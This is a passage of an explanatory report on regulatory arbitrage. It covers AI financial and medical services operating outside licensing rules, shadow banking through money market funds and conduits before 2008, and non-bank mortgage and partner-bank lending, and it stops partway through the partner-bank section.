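# AI agents and the limits of licensing: regulatory arbitrage in financial advice, brokerage and medical triage

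## What licensing rules cover and how a service can fall outside them

Licensing laws reserve certain services for people or firms that have a regulator's permission. In most countries, anyone who treats patients, manages other people's savings or places trades for customers needs a licence, and working without one can be a crime. AI systems now do parts of this work, such as suggesting investments, sending orders to brokers and telling patients how urgent their symptoms are. The companies behind them often have no licence. Some of these companies plainly need one, some offer services the law doesn't cover, and for others it is unclear whether the law applies.

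The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between activities that need a licence and those that do not. A company engages in regulatory arbitrage when it supplies much the same service in a form that carries lighter legal duties. This is usually lawful, and whether it is bad for customers depends on how much the avoided duties would have benefited them.

### Why some services need a licence

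In a 1963 article on medical care, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that people normally learn whether a product is any good from repeated purchases, their own or other people's, but that severe illness gives them too few chances to do so. The doctor also knows far more than the patient about what a treatment is likely to do, and both are aware of this.

Savings products have a similar problem that lasts for decades, which the economist David Llewellyn described in *The Economic Rationale for Financial Regulation* (1999). Someone who buys a pension cannot judge its quality at the point of sale, however much information she has, because its value also depends on what the firm does afterwards. If the result is poor, she will struggle to tell bad luck from incompetence. If the firm fails, she may be left with nothing at an age when she cannot start again, whereas customers of a failed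 manufacturer ordinarily still have the product they bought.

Licensing deals with this partly through competence tests before entry, such as medical examinations, and partly through duties that last as long as the business does. In Britain the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) licenses advice firms. Its Consumer Duty requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the FCA also requires them to recommend only investments that suit the client. The FCA's *IPRU-INV 13 Financial Resources Requirements for Personal Investment Firms* normally requires an advice firm to hold capital of at least £20,000, or 5 to 10 percent of its annual income if that is more. The minimum is £500,000 for a firm that offers targeted support, a new service in which firms make recommendations to groups of similar customers. Each firm must also buy professional indemnity insurance, which pays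 out when clients bring claims over its work. The minimum cover is £500,000 for most firms that have income up to £3 million and do not also sell insurance.

A customer with a complaint can go to an ombudsman instead of a court. Since April 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service has been able to order a firm to pay up to £455,000 over anything it did from April 2019 onwards.

Licensing does not guarantee good advice. The trade journal Compliance Monitor's *Up to 1,550 personal investment firms in line for 'redress capital' provisions* reported FCA calculations that customers of British advice firms received £760 million in compensation between 2016 and 2022, 95 percent of it relating to 75 of about 5,000 firms. Licensed firms still did a good deal of harm, but their customers got compensation through a system that an unlicensed company's customers do not have.

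Licensing also has drawbacks. Arrow noted that medical licensing is usually defended as guaranteeing a minimum of quality, and that it does this by restricting supply, which raises the price. It excludes less trained people who could do simple jobs more cheaply; he thought immunisation might be one. Someone who cannot afford the licensed service may get no service at all. Supporters of AI advice make much the same argument today.

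### The three-part test

British financial law shows the usual shape of a licensing test. Nobody may carry on a "regulated activity" in the United Kingdom without authorisation, the British word for a financial licence, unless an exemption applies. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned from its former official Sheldon Mills, reduces the question to three parts:

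1. Is the activity on the statutory list? Advising on investments, arranging deals and managing a portfolio all are.
2. Is the product on the list? Caws (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Perimeter Guidance on Regulated Activities (PERG)*, gives shares, debentures (a form of company debt), warrants and fund units as examples.
3. Does the person do it "by way of business"?

A service has to meet all three conditions to be covered. A dealer who tells customers which antique clock will hold its value is acting as a business, but is not covered because clocks are not on the list of products. Shares are on the list, but a colleague who recommends one over lunch is not covered either, because they are not giving the advice as a business.

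The business test requires more judgement than the lists. Under the FCA's *PERG 2 Authorisation and regulated activities*, it depends on how continuous the activity is, whether it has a commercial element, its scale, and its proportion to the person's other activities. No single factor is likely to be decisive. A burial society that sells funeral plans to members of its own religion, without seeking profit, is probably not acting by way of business even if it sells them constantly and on a large scale. The test is narrower for shares and similar investments, because the regulated activity must itself amount to a business.

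That wording gives the makers of general-purpose AI models an argument that a stockbroker does not have. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, were not built for one profession or task, and their makers can point out that questions about pensions are a small share of what people ask the models. Whether the argument would succeed is unsettled, and Mills wants the FCA to look into it.

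Even after the three questions, a service can fall outside the rules if the activity takes place outside the United Kingdom or if one of the law's many exclusions and exemptions applies. Anyone who operates without a required authorisation faces up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine, though having taken all reasonable precautions is a defence. A court may also refuse to enforce an unauthorised firm's agreements with its customers. The Treasury decides which activities are regulated, and the FCA can only recommend changes.

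### Rules for kinds of firm and rules for kinds of activity

Britain's test is based on what someone does, so it is an example of activity-based regulation, in which rules apply to anyone who performs a given activity. Mills says the FCA can regulate a listed activity whether a bank, a technology firm or even a dentist performs it. Entity-based regulation, by contrast, applies to a whole firm because it is a certain kind of firm, such as a bank.

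Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*, classify rules by what they constrain. A bank's minimum capital requirement ties its funding to the riskiness of its loans, so it restrains a combination of activities inside one firm and counts as entity-based. A cap on mortgages relative to the value of the home is activity-based because it restricts one activity regardless of the lender's other business. They add that in practice such caps may apply only to banks. A cap of that kind is still activity-based in form, but it covers only one type of firm, so a borrower who wants a bigger mortgage can go to a lender that is not a bank.

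The IMF's *Effective Shadow Banking Regulation Must Cover Activities and Entities* (2014), a grid of firm types and activity types, shows how business can move outside either kind of rule. If the rules cover only one type of firm, another type can do the same business outside them, and if they cover only one activity, firms can switch to a different activity with a similar economic result. British finance is mainly exposed to the second problem. An AI company may fall outside the rules if what its product does is not quite "advising" or "arranging", but not simply because it is an AI company. Regulators and economists disagree about which type of rule should carry more weight.

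### Four situations that people call a loophole

The word "loophole" covers several different situations, and they need different remedies.

One way a service can operate outside licensing is by breaking the law unnoticed. For example, a man might manage his neighbours' portfolios for a fee without authorisation or the FCA's knowledge. The rules rightly cover what he does, so the regulator's problem is detecting it.

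Restructuring to fit an exemption is different because the company has read the rule and designed its business around it. British doorstep lenders are a mild example. They often send self-employed agents to customers' homes to arrange loans and collect repayments. The FCA says such an agent probably needs no authorisation of his own if certain conditions are met. Among them, he must work for only one lender, and that lender must hold every permission the work would require, control him by contract and accept full responsibility for what he does. A lender can draft its contracts to meet these conditions. The borrower loses little, since a licensed firm is still responsible for the agent. Other exemptions leave no one responsible, and the remedy is to rewrite them.

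Some gaps in licensing rules are unforeseen. The order that lists Britain's regulated activities dates from 2001, eight years before Bitcoin. According to a 2026 FCA consultation paper, regulations that take effect on 25 October 2027 will add new cryptoasset activities to the list, and firms will need authorisation for them. Extending the list is the standard way to close such a gap, but it can be slow, as the 18 years between Bitcoin's launch and these regulations show.

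Finally, a regulator may know that a company is breaking a rule and still do nothing. It may lack staff, doubt that it would win in court, or have decided that the service does more good than harm. A new law would add nothing because a rule already applies, although to a customer this looks just like a gap in the rules. The company also risks enforcement if the regulator changes its mind.

Regulatory arbitrage includes restructuring a service to fall outside a rule and offering one in a gap the rule didn't foresee, whether or not the company looked for the gap. It does not include breaking the rule, even if the breach goes undetected. Real cases can be hard to classify, especially when the test requires judgement, as "by way of business" does. A company may sincerely believe the rule doesn't cover its service, while an opposing lawyer sees a breach that hasn't been enforced against.

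### How much of the price difference is arbitrage?

Unlicensed AI services are often far cheaper than licensed human ones, but not all of the difference comes from the lack of regulation. The invented figures below illustrate why.

| Provider (invented figures) | Labour or computing | Compliance | Cost per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed human | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Licensed AI | 10 | 100 | 110 |
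| Unlicensed AI | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The unlicensed AI costs 290 less than the human. A licensed AI would also save 190 of that, so that part comes from the technology. The other 100 comes from not performing the duties that licensing requires. Attributing the full 290 to arbitrage would overstate its effect nearly threefold.

Compliance makes up a third of a human provider's cost but about nine tenths of a licensed AI service's. When two AI services compete, the licence accounts for the entire difference in cost, and the unlicensed one can charge an eleventh of the licensed one's price. The incentive to operate outside the licensing rules should therefore grow as the technology gets cheaper, even if the rules don't change.

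The example assumes that compliance costs the same for both licensed providers, but the costs may differ. Software can keep its own records cheaply, while testing a model that answers anything a customer types could be expensive. The 100 spent on compliance also pays for duties that can protect the client. She gains by choosing the unlicensed AI over the licensed one only if those duties are worth less than 100 to her in losses avoided or repaid. She is badly placed to judge that, for the same reasons that led legislators to require a licence. A client who could never have afforded 110 is choosing between the cheap service and none.

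### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as placing an order, as well as producing text. Licensing tests developed around separate jobs, with advisers giving advice and brokers making trades. Mills describes how one app can move from one job to another as a customer first asks it for information, later lets it compare options and recommend one, and eventually lets it complete the steps within limits she has set.

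A single conversation with an app can move from guidance to regulated advice and then to managing investments. Suppose a saver asks what an index fund is. The answer is guidance, which in British finance means giving information or narrowing options without making a personal recommendation. If she then asks which of two funds suits her, a reply that picks one may be regulated advice, which is a personal recommendation on a regulated product. Only an authorised firm may give such advice as a business. If she then tells the app to choose investments for her with £200 a month, it has discretion, the power to decide what to buy or sell for a customer without asking first. Whoever provides that service may be managing investments, which is a separate regulated activity.

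It may also be unclear who "whoever" refers to. One company may have made the model, another the app, and a broker may hold the account. If the investment goes badly, the model's maker can reply that it supplied only software, the app company that it passed on the saver's instructions, and the broker that it executed a valid order. The saver herself set the limits. Mills expects licensed firms to remain responsible for their services even when they use another company's model. That helps if the firm that made the recommendation is licensed, but much less if the recommendation came from the app and only the broker is licensed.

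The chain can be longer, because the user of an AI agent need not be a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot a medical question. The chatbot then queries a specialist medical agent and so becomes that agent's user.

The same paper is the source of the five-level scale Mills uses to describe how much an AI system does by itself. Each level is named after the role left to the human.

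| Human's role | What happens | Example in retail finance |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI helps on demand | Summarises a product's terms |
| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | Compares savings products, with the customer refining the search |
| Consultant | AI leads, human gives guidance | Builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences |
| Approver | AI acts, human signs off key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval |
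| Observer | AI acts within limits set in advance, human monitors | Executes approved actions and logs them for review |

The label "consultant" is confusing because it refers to the human here but to the AI in another scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces. In that scale, the AI works only when a human calls on it.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still stop and ask before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent can use. An agent with only a calculator may run unsupervised, but it cannot buy shares. Both matter for licensing. Connecting an app to a brokerage account makes trading possible, and a confirmation button can determine whether the app has discretion. A company can therefore move its product from one legal category to another with a small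 change to the interface, without altering the model.

The approve button may not protect customers much. A customer who taps "approve" on every order without reading it is formally an approver but acts almost as an observer. Mills raises a similar worry about employees who review AI output inside firms, who may be overloaded or rely on it too readily. He finds that existing rules work well when the human is an operator, collaborator or consultant, but are strained when the human is an approver or observer. A customer who consented once, months ago, may not have understood the thousands of small decisions that followed, and may lose money before she notices any of them.

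## Banking outside banks before the 2008 crisis

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years. This works as long as most depositors leave their money in. If many want it back at once, the bank has to sell loans quickly and at a loss, so anyone who expects a rush has a reason to withdraw first. Governments deal with this by insuring deposits and letting banks borrow from the central bank in an emergency. In return, they make banks hold capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

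A shadow bank is a firm or fund that does what banks do, such as funding long-term loans with short-term money, without a bank's licence. Money market funds and asset-backed commercial paper conduits were two important kinds before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The funds collected savers' cash, and the conduits used some of it to buy loans and mortgage securities.

### Money market funds

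In 1933 Congress banned interest on US current accounts and had the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, cap the rates on savings accounts. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) traces the caps to a theory that banks in the 1920s had competed too hard for deposits and bought bad investments to pay for them. For three decades the caps hardly mattered. In 1955 Treasury bills (short-term government debt) paid 1¾ percent, while a savings account could pay up to 2½. By 1966 bills paid nearly 5 percent, and rates kept climbing until the early 1980s. The Fed often raised the caps, but they still lagged market rates, so banks gave depositors toasters and umbrellas in place of the interest they couldn't pay.

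Money market funds, the first of which opened in 1972, paid the market rate. A fund pools its customers' cash, buys Treasury bills, short-term company debt and similar instruments, and passes on the earnings, minus costs. There were 36 funds in 1975 and 90 in 1980 (Federal Reserve History, *Money Market Mutual Funds*, 2025). According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the funds held almost $4 billion by mid-1975 and then stopped growing until interest rates rose sharply again. Volcker (1981), then the Fed's chairman, told Congress that the funds had grown by more than $100 billion since the end of 1978.

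The share price of an ordinary investment fund moves with the value of the fund's investments, but money market funds kept theirs at $1.00. A customer with 5,000 shares could therefore think of them as $5,000 in the bank, and from 1974 some funds let customers write cheques. To keep the price steady, a fund could value an investment at what it had paid and recognise any change in value only gradually. It could also round its share price to the nearest cent, so that shares worth 99.6 cents still counted as $1.00.

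The 1933 law also barred firms outside the banking system from offering deposits and cheque services. In 1979 the Bowery Savings Bank asked the Justice Department whether the funds were breaking it, and the department declined to say that they were. According to Federal Reserve History, the department based its reasoning on what customers legally owned. A depositor is a creditor owed a fixed sum by the bank, while a fund's customer is a shareholder who bears any rise or fall in the investments. The department thought cheque-writing was a "formality" that didn't change this. That was a fair description of the contract, but the funds tried to keep customers from ever seeing a rise or fall.

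The funds therefore needed no bank licence. They held no capital against losses, their customers had no deposit insurance, and they did not have to keep reserves at the Fed, where banks' reserves then earned no interest. Volcker wanted Congress to extend the reserve requirement to the funds. The industry and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment funds, argued that the funds differed enough from banks, and Congress did not do so. The SEC had tried in 1977 to restrict the accounting behind the $1.00 price. After strong resistance from the industry, it granted exemptions, and in 1983 it adopted a rule that instead limited how long-dated, risky or hard to sell the funds' investments could be.

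Congress decided to remove the interest caps that money market funds had been created to avoid. Large depositors had always had other places to put their money, and President Carter called the caps "unfair to the small saver". A 1980 law began to phase them out for savings accounts, and from 1982 banks could offer accounts that paid market rates. Even so, there were 649 money market funds by 1990, which suggests that customers had come to value them for more than higher interest.

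The fixed price made the funds vulnerable to runs. For example, a fund with 1,000 shares and investments worth $996 would have shares worth 99.6 cents each, which rounds to $1.00. If the holders of 500 shares left, the fund would pay them $500 and have $496 left for the other 500 shares. Those would be worth 99.2 cents each, which no longer rounds to a dollar. The remaining holders would bear the whole loss. Marcia Stigum described such a run in a 1978 book on the money market, but such runs remained mostly hypothetical for decades. When funds made losses in 1980, 1989 to 1990 and 1994, the financial companies that ran them covered the shortfall in every case but one.

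### How a conduit worked

Commercial paper is a company's short-term IOU. It is asset-backed when a pool of loans or securities stands behind it, and a conduit is a shell company that exists to hold such a pool and issue the paper. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, used data from the rating agency Moody's on practically every conduit that operated between 2001 and 2009. The typical arrangement ran as follows:

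1. A bank, known as the sponsor, sets up the conduit as a separate legal entity.
2. The conduit buys assets that take three to five years to pay off. Some are loans the sponsor made, and others are securities from elsewhere.
3. It pays for them by selling commercial paper that falls due within 30 days, mostly to money market funds.
4. When the paper falls due, the conduit sells new paper to repay the old.
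5. If nobody will buy the new paper, the sponsor steps in under a guarantee and the investors get their money back in full.

The conduit borrowed short-term and lent long-term, as a bank does, with a guarantee from its sponsor. How much capital the sponsor needed depended on the wording of that guarantee.

Under a credit guarantee, the sponsor pays even if the conduit's assets have defaulted. US regulators treated this like a loan on the bank's own books and required the same capital. Under a liquidity guarantee, the sponsor pays only if the assets are not in default. Regulators saw this as cover against a temporary shortage of buyers and required no capital if the guarantee ran for a year or less.

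Banks learned to write liquidity guarantees that worked like credit guarantees. The contracts defined default by a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. Since the paper fell due within weeks, investors could almost always get out at full value before the assets officially defaulted. In January 2007, liquidity guarantees covered 61 percent of the roughly $1.2 trillion of paper outstanding, and credit guarantees covered 13 percent. The rest had weaker protection. Some conduits could postpone repayment, usually by up to 60 days, and others, known as structured investment vehicles, also issued longer-term debt that nobody guaranteed.

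### The capital calculation

International rules at the time required banks to hold capital equal to 8 percent of their assets, weighted for risk. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 percent. Banks first converted a guarantee into an equivalent amount of lending by applying a conversion factor. At a factor of 10 percent, a guarantee on $100 of loans counted as a $10 loan.

| Where $100 of loans sits | Calculation | Capital needed |
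|---|---|---|
| On the bank's books | 100 × 100% × 8% | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a short-term liquidity guarantee, before 30 September 2004 | 100 × 0% × 100% × 8% | $0 |
| The same, from 30 September 2004 | 100 × 10% × 100% × 8% | $0.80 |
| The same, if the bank also gives a credit guarantee on a tenth of the pool | (10 × 100% + 90 × 10%) × 8% | $1.52 |

Most conduits with liquidity guarantees also had some credit guarantee of the kind in the last row. The amounts also depend on the asset. Securities rated AAA, the top rating, had a risk weight of 20 percent, so $100 of them required $1.60 of capital on the bank's books and 16 cents in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, which is still 90 percent less.

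The 10 percent factor comes from a rule that the Federal Reserve Board (2004) and three other US agencies announced on 20 July 2004. The Federal Register published the rule, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), on 28 July, and it took effect on 30 September. By itself, the factor tightened capital requirements, because it replaced a factor of zero.

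In another part of the same rule, the agencies gave banks relief by letting them leave conduit assets out of the capital calculation, temporarily from October 2003 and permanently from 2004. The energy company Enron had hidden debt in vehicles much like conduits, and after its collapse the US accounting standards board required companies to put many such vehicles on their own balance sheets. Without the exclusion, banks would have had to hold the full $8 of capital per $100 of conduit assets. American Banker's *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules* reported that some people saw the interim version as a relief package for the conduit industry.

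The agencies defended this by arguing that sponsors faced only limited risk. They had first proposed a factor of 20 percent, which would have doubled the 80 cents. Seven of the 13 commenters objected that this was too high given the low past losses on such guarantees, and one argued that it would put US banks at a disadvantage to foreign banks and non-bank lenders. The agencies generally agreed and halved the factor to 10 percent. The low losses came from years without a serious run, so they were poor evidence of what the guarantees would cost during one.

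US banks still faced the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets without risk weights. The agencies refused to exempt conduits that were on a bank's balance sheet, so the banks took them off again. Acharya and colleagues explain that the accounting standard allowed this if an outside investor took on the conduit's expected loss, which was tiny because past defaults had been rare. By one industry estimate, the notes that banks sold for this purpose came to about 0.1 percent of conduit assets. Citibank restructured two large conduits and kept less than $1 billion of its roughly $93 billion in conduit assets on its balance sheet.

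### Was it really arbitrage?

The amount of paper outstanding hardly grew between late 2001 and late 2004, while the rules were in doubt, and then grew rapidly. It reached $1.3 trillion in July 2007, twice the level of January 2004. The timing fits a regulatory motive, but most kinds of lending also grew during the credit boom of those years.

Comparisons between banks and between countries are more convincing. Acharya and colleagues found that among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their assets sponsored more commercial paper with liquidity guarantees. They found no such pattern for credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but did not reduce the capital banks had to hold. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

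Conduits appear to have been profitable only because they avoided the 8 percent capital requirement. Acharya and colleagues estimate that this saved a bank about 0.40 percent of the conduit's assets a year. They cite figures for two banks, Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon, which earned about 0.10 percent. With full capital, the business would have lost about 0.30 percent a year. The estimate relies on only two banks, but the margin would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion.

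### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day the premium that conduits paid over the Fed's overnight rate rose from 0.10 to 1.50 percentage points. Money market funds and other investors stopped renewing the conduits' commercial paper, and by December the market for it had shrunk to $833 billion.

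Securitisation, which turns loans into securities for investors to buy, is supposed to move the risk from banks to those investors. Acharya and colleagues checked what happened to anyone who held conduit paper when the run began:

| Type of guarantee | Paper in July 2007 | Share in default by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | $204 billion | 0% |
| Liquidity | $844 billion | 0% |
| Repayment could be postponed | $243 billion | 7.4% |
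| Structured investment vehicle | $104 billion | 16.6% |

The banks had kept nearly all the risk. If conduit assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value, sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, while outside investors lost roughly $2 billion to $5 billion. These rates are assumptions because banks did not publish their actual loss rates, and one sponsor, State Street, reported a loss that works out to over 22 percent before tax. The totals are therefore rough, but sponsors bear nearly all of the loss at either assumed rate.

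Some banks failed as a result. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had guaranteed $12.5 billion of commercial paper but had only $1.3 billion of capital. It needed a bailout on 17 August 2007, eight days after the run began. An 8 percent capital requirement would not have covered every loss on this scale, but Acharya and colleagues argue that it would have made most conduits not worth setting up.

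### The size of the sector and the case in its favour

In *Shadow Banking*, first published by the New York Fed in 2010, Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues (2013) put the shadow banking sector's gross liabilities at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with around $14 trillion for traditional banks. The gross figure counts some money more than once, because a mortgage might pass into a security, the security into a conduit, and the conduit's paper into a money market fund, each of which has its own liabilities. The total also includes the debts and mortgage securities of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that Congress created. It measures how much balance sheet the sector used, which was much more than it lent to households and firms.

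Pozsar and colleagues think only some of this was arbitrage. They describe a "parallel" banking system that grew because specialists were better than banks at certain jobs. Finance companies, for example, lent to customers banks did not serve, such as car buyers with poor credit records and airlines with low credit ratings. The sector as a whole made borrowing significantly cheaper before the crisis, but it also made crises more severe and credit more expensive in downturns.

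Money market funds have the strongest claim to have met a real demand. They paid small savers a market return that the law denied them at a bank, and Congress eventually agreed that the law was wrong. Conduits are harder to defend on these grounds because, although they financed ordinary commerce, banks could have made the same loans themselves. About 35 percent of conduit paper came from conduits that mainly held receivables, such as customers' unpaid bills. Moody's explained in 2003 that a direct loan against the same assets would require the bank to hold capital, which a conduit let it avoid. Borrowers may have got cheaper credit as a result, but partly because there was so little capital to absorb losses. Economists have since tried to separate the effects of regulation and technology on the growth of non-bank mortgage lending, where both played a part.

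### The run on the Reserve Primary Fund

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The Reserve Primary Fund, a New York money market fund with $65 billion at the end of August, held $785 million of Lehman's debt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Money market fund ‘breaks the buck’ on Lehman IOUs* (2008). That was about 1.2 percent of the fund. If every investor had stayed, a total loss on that debt would have cost little more than a cent a share.

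As investors left, the fund's assets fell by $27.3 billion in two days, to $35.3 billion, according to a report at the time by Crane Data, which tracks the industry. If all of those investors had received a full dollar per share, the rest would have lost about 2.2 cents per share, for the same reason as in the invented fund above. But the fund halted many of the withdrawals. On 16 September it cut its share price to 97 cents, known in the trade as "breaking the buck". A year later Crane Data reported that investors might get back about 99 cents per share.

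By then the damage had spread, and investors pulled more than $400 billion out of funds that held company debt, although most of these funds had no Lehman problem on this scale. Companies that relied on the funds to buy their commercial paper suddenly had trouble borrowing. The investors' fear had some basis. In *Twenty‑Eight Money Market Funds That Could Have Broken the Buck*, Cipriani, Holscher and colleagues (2013) used data released later to show that other funds had come close to the same fate.

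The run slowed only when the government intervened three days after the Reserve announcement. The Treasury offered to guarantee existing investments in the funds, as much as $3 trillion according to InvestmentNews' *Money market fund guarantee program to end* (2009). The Fed, which ordinarily lends only to banks, lent banks money to buy asset-backed paper from the funds. The Treasury's guarantee gave fund investors protection much like deposit insurance, although the Justice Department had distinguished them from depositors in 1979.

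The guarantee ended on 18 September 2009. *Treasury Announces Expiration of Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* (U.S. Treasury, 2009) reports that the program had no losses and earned about $1.2 billion in fees. The guarantee may have been worth more than that to the funds, because they bought it in the middle of a run, when no private insurer could have offered anything similar, and had paid no premiums in the decades before.

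### What the reforms changed

The SEC tightened its rules for money market funds in 2010. The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reform; Amendments to Form PF* (2014) then ended the fixed $1.00 share price for funds that serve institutional investors and hold more than government debt, because those investors had historically been the quickest to withdraw their money. Shares in these funds now have to trade at the market value of the underlying investments. Other funds could keep the $1.00 price.

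The SEC also let funds charge fees or suspend withdrawals during a run. When the pandemic began in 2020, this gave investors a new reason to leave early, before a fund could block withdrawals, and Federal Reserve History concludes that the measure made the runs worse. The Fed again made emergency loans to support the funds, and in 2023 the SEC largely dropped the fees and suspensions. Much of the money has meanwhile moved into funds that buy only government securities. These funds are safer but still have no deposit insurance and no normal access to Fed loans. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed in 2008, said in 2023 that its inability to lend to non-banks in ordinary times was a structural flaw that Congress had never corrected.

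Regulators brought conduits much more fully under bank capital rules. In Europe, new international rules that banks were adopting in 2007 raised the capital required for a liquidity guarantee from zero to 20 percent of that required for assets on the balance sheet. In January 2010 the US agencies abolished the exclusion they had made permanent in 2004. A US bank that must show a conduit on its balance sheet now has to hold capital against the conduit's assets as it would against its own.

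Both changes apply to banks, and Pozsar and colleagues warned that stricter capital standards for banks would probably make it more profitable to do the same business elsewhere. Non-bank finance has grown. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, tracks it in 29 jurisdictions that produce over 90 percent of world output, according to its *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025). Mondo Visione's *FSB Reports Continued Growth In Nonbank Financial Intermediation In 2024* (2025) gives the FSB's latest total as $256.8 trillion for 2024. XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026) reports that this was 51 percent of the world's financial assets and that it had grown 9.4 percent in a year, twice as fast as the banks.

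These figures are not comparable with the $22 trillion of 2007 because they cover the world instead of the United States and include pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds, most of which have their own regulators and do nothing like banking. The FSB examines a narrower group whose activities are more likely to cause trouble. It finds that banks and non-banks remain closely tied, since non-banks keep deposits at banks, borrow from them and buy their securities. Information is worst for private credit, in which funds lend directly to companies. The FSB reports that regulators' data on it are severely limited, which makes it hard for them to judge how much risk would come back to the banks in a crisis.

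## Fintech firms, partner banks and buy-now-pay-later

Since the 2008 financial crisis, much consumer lending has moved to companies that are not banks. Many are fintech firms, which provide financial services mostly through software. It is hard to say how much of the growth is regulatory arbitrage, because a lender with lighter regulation and a better website could be winning customers for either reason.

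### Mortgages outside the banks

Banks made around 60 percent of US home-purchase mortgages in 2008 and 35 percent in 2023. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave these figures in a speech, *Revitalizing bank mortgage lending, one step with Basel* (Bowman, 2026). Non-banks made 59.2 percent of mortgages of all kinds by value in 2025, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Top mortgage lenders post big gains in 2025 as originations grow* (2026).

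Non-bank lenders need state licences and must follow the consumer rules on mortgages, but bank capital rules don't apply to them because they take no deposits. *Interest Rates and Nonbank Market Share in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Pandolfo, Acker and An, 2025) describes how they fund loans instead. A lender might borrow $100,000 to make a loan and then sell the loan for $102,000 to a buyer that packages it into a security. The lender pays interest and running costs out of the $2,000 difference and keeps what is left as profit. Non-banks sold more than 95 percent of their mortgages between 2018 and 2023.

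Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, tried to separate the effects of regulation and technology. They studied US mortgage lending from 2007 to 2015, when the share of shadow banks, which they define as mortgage lenders that do not take deposits, nearly doubled.

Their first method was to compare places. Four changes had made mortgage lending harder for banks after the crisis:

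- Regulators raised capital requirements.
- They also raised the capital that banks need for mortgage servicing rights.
- Banks faced lawsuits over earlier mortgages.
- The government closed one bank supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and moved its banks to another.

Each change affected some banks more than others, and the most affected banks did more of their business in certain places. If regulation was driving banks out, banks should have retreated most where those affected banks had been strongest. Buchak and colleagues found this pattern for all four changes, and shadow banks took over part of the business that banks gave up.

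Bank capital rules can favour non-banks, as with mortgage servicing rights. A lender that sells a mortgage often keeps the job of collecting the payments for a fee, and the expected profit is an asset called a servicing right. US regulators tightened the capital rules for these rights in 2013, especially for banks with large holdings. Banks must hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and servicing rights now have a risk weight of 250 percent, so $100 of them requires $20 of capital. A non-bank that owns the same rights is not subject to this requirement.

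The comparisons show that regulation mattered, but they don't measure how much of the national growth it explains. To estimate that, Buchak and colleagues built a model of competition between lenders. It attributes roughly 60 percent of shadow banks' growth to regulation and roughly 30 percent to technology. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and their 2017 draft put them at about 55 and 35 percent.

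Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest than other lenders, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan. Borrowers seem to have accepted the higher rate for the convenience.

The 60 percent figure is less useful for the years after 2015, because interest rates also affect who makes mortgages. Pandolfo and colleagues found that the non-bank share of standard mortgages rose by nearly 20 percentage points as rates fell between 2019 and 2021, then dropped by more than 10 points as rates rose in 2022 and 2023. When rates are high, banks can still fund loans with cheap deposits, while non-banks have to pay the market rate. Changes in regulation are unlikely to explain swings this fast.

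The effects of regulation and technology are also hard to separate. Banks took an average of 6.5 days longer than non-banks to process an application, and 14 days longer during the refinancing boom of 2020 and 2021. Pandolfo and colleagues mention old computer systems and heavier compliance as possible reasons. Both apply if a bank is slow because its old system has to run more compliance checks.

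Bowman notes that the banks' share was unusually high in 2008, the starting date, because some large non-banks had just gone out of business, so part of the later shift was a recovery by non-banks.

Shadow banks also needed buyers for their loans, in addition to lighter rules. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) found in *Bank Balance Sheet Capacity and the Limits of Shadow Banks* that shadow banks replaced banks where loans were easy to turn into securities, but made much less headway where lenders had to keep loans on their own books.

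Bowman thinks the shift has hurt some borrowers. During the pandemic, borrowers were more likely to be allowed to pause their payments if those payments went to a bank rather than a non-bank. Regulators can also keep a large bank's servicing running if the bank fails, but they have fewer ways to do this for a non-bank. Her main remedy is lighter rules for banks. The planned changes would end the especially harsh treatment of large holdings of servicing rights, and might require less capital for mortgages that are small relative to the value of the home. By May 2026 the Federal Reserve had formally proposed changes to the capital rules. Congress had responded similarly to money market funds, by lifting the interest caps on banks.

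### Lending on a partner bank's licence

Other lenders depend on a bank's licence but leave most of the work to a fintech firm. The main attraction is the interest rate. Many US states cap the interest on small loans, but a bank with a state licence can generally charge borrowers elsewhere whatever its home state allows. Congress gave state banks this right in 1980, when interest rates were high, so that they could compete with national banks, as Orrick's *Tenth Circuit Narrows Scope of State Bank Rate Preemption* (2025) explains. An online lender without a bank licence has no such right. A typical partnership gets round this as follows:

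1. The online lender advertises the loan and takes the application.
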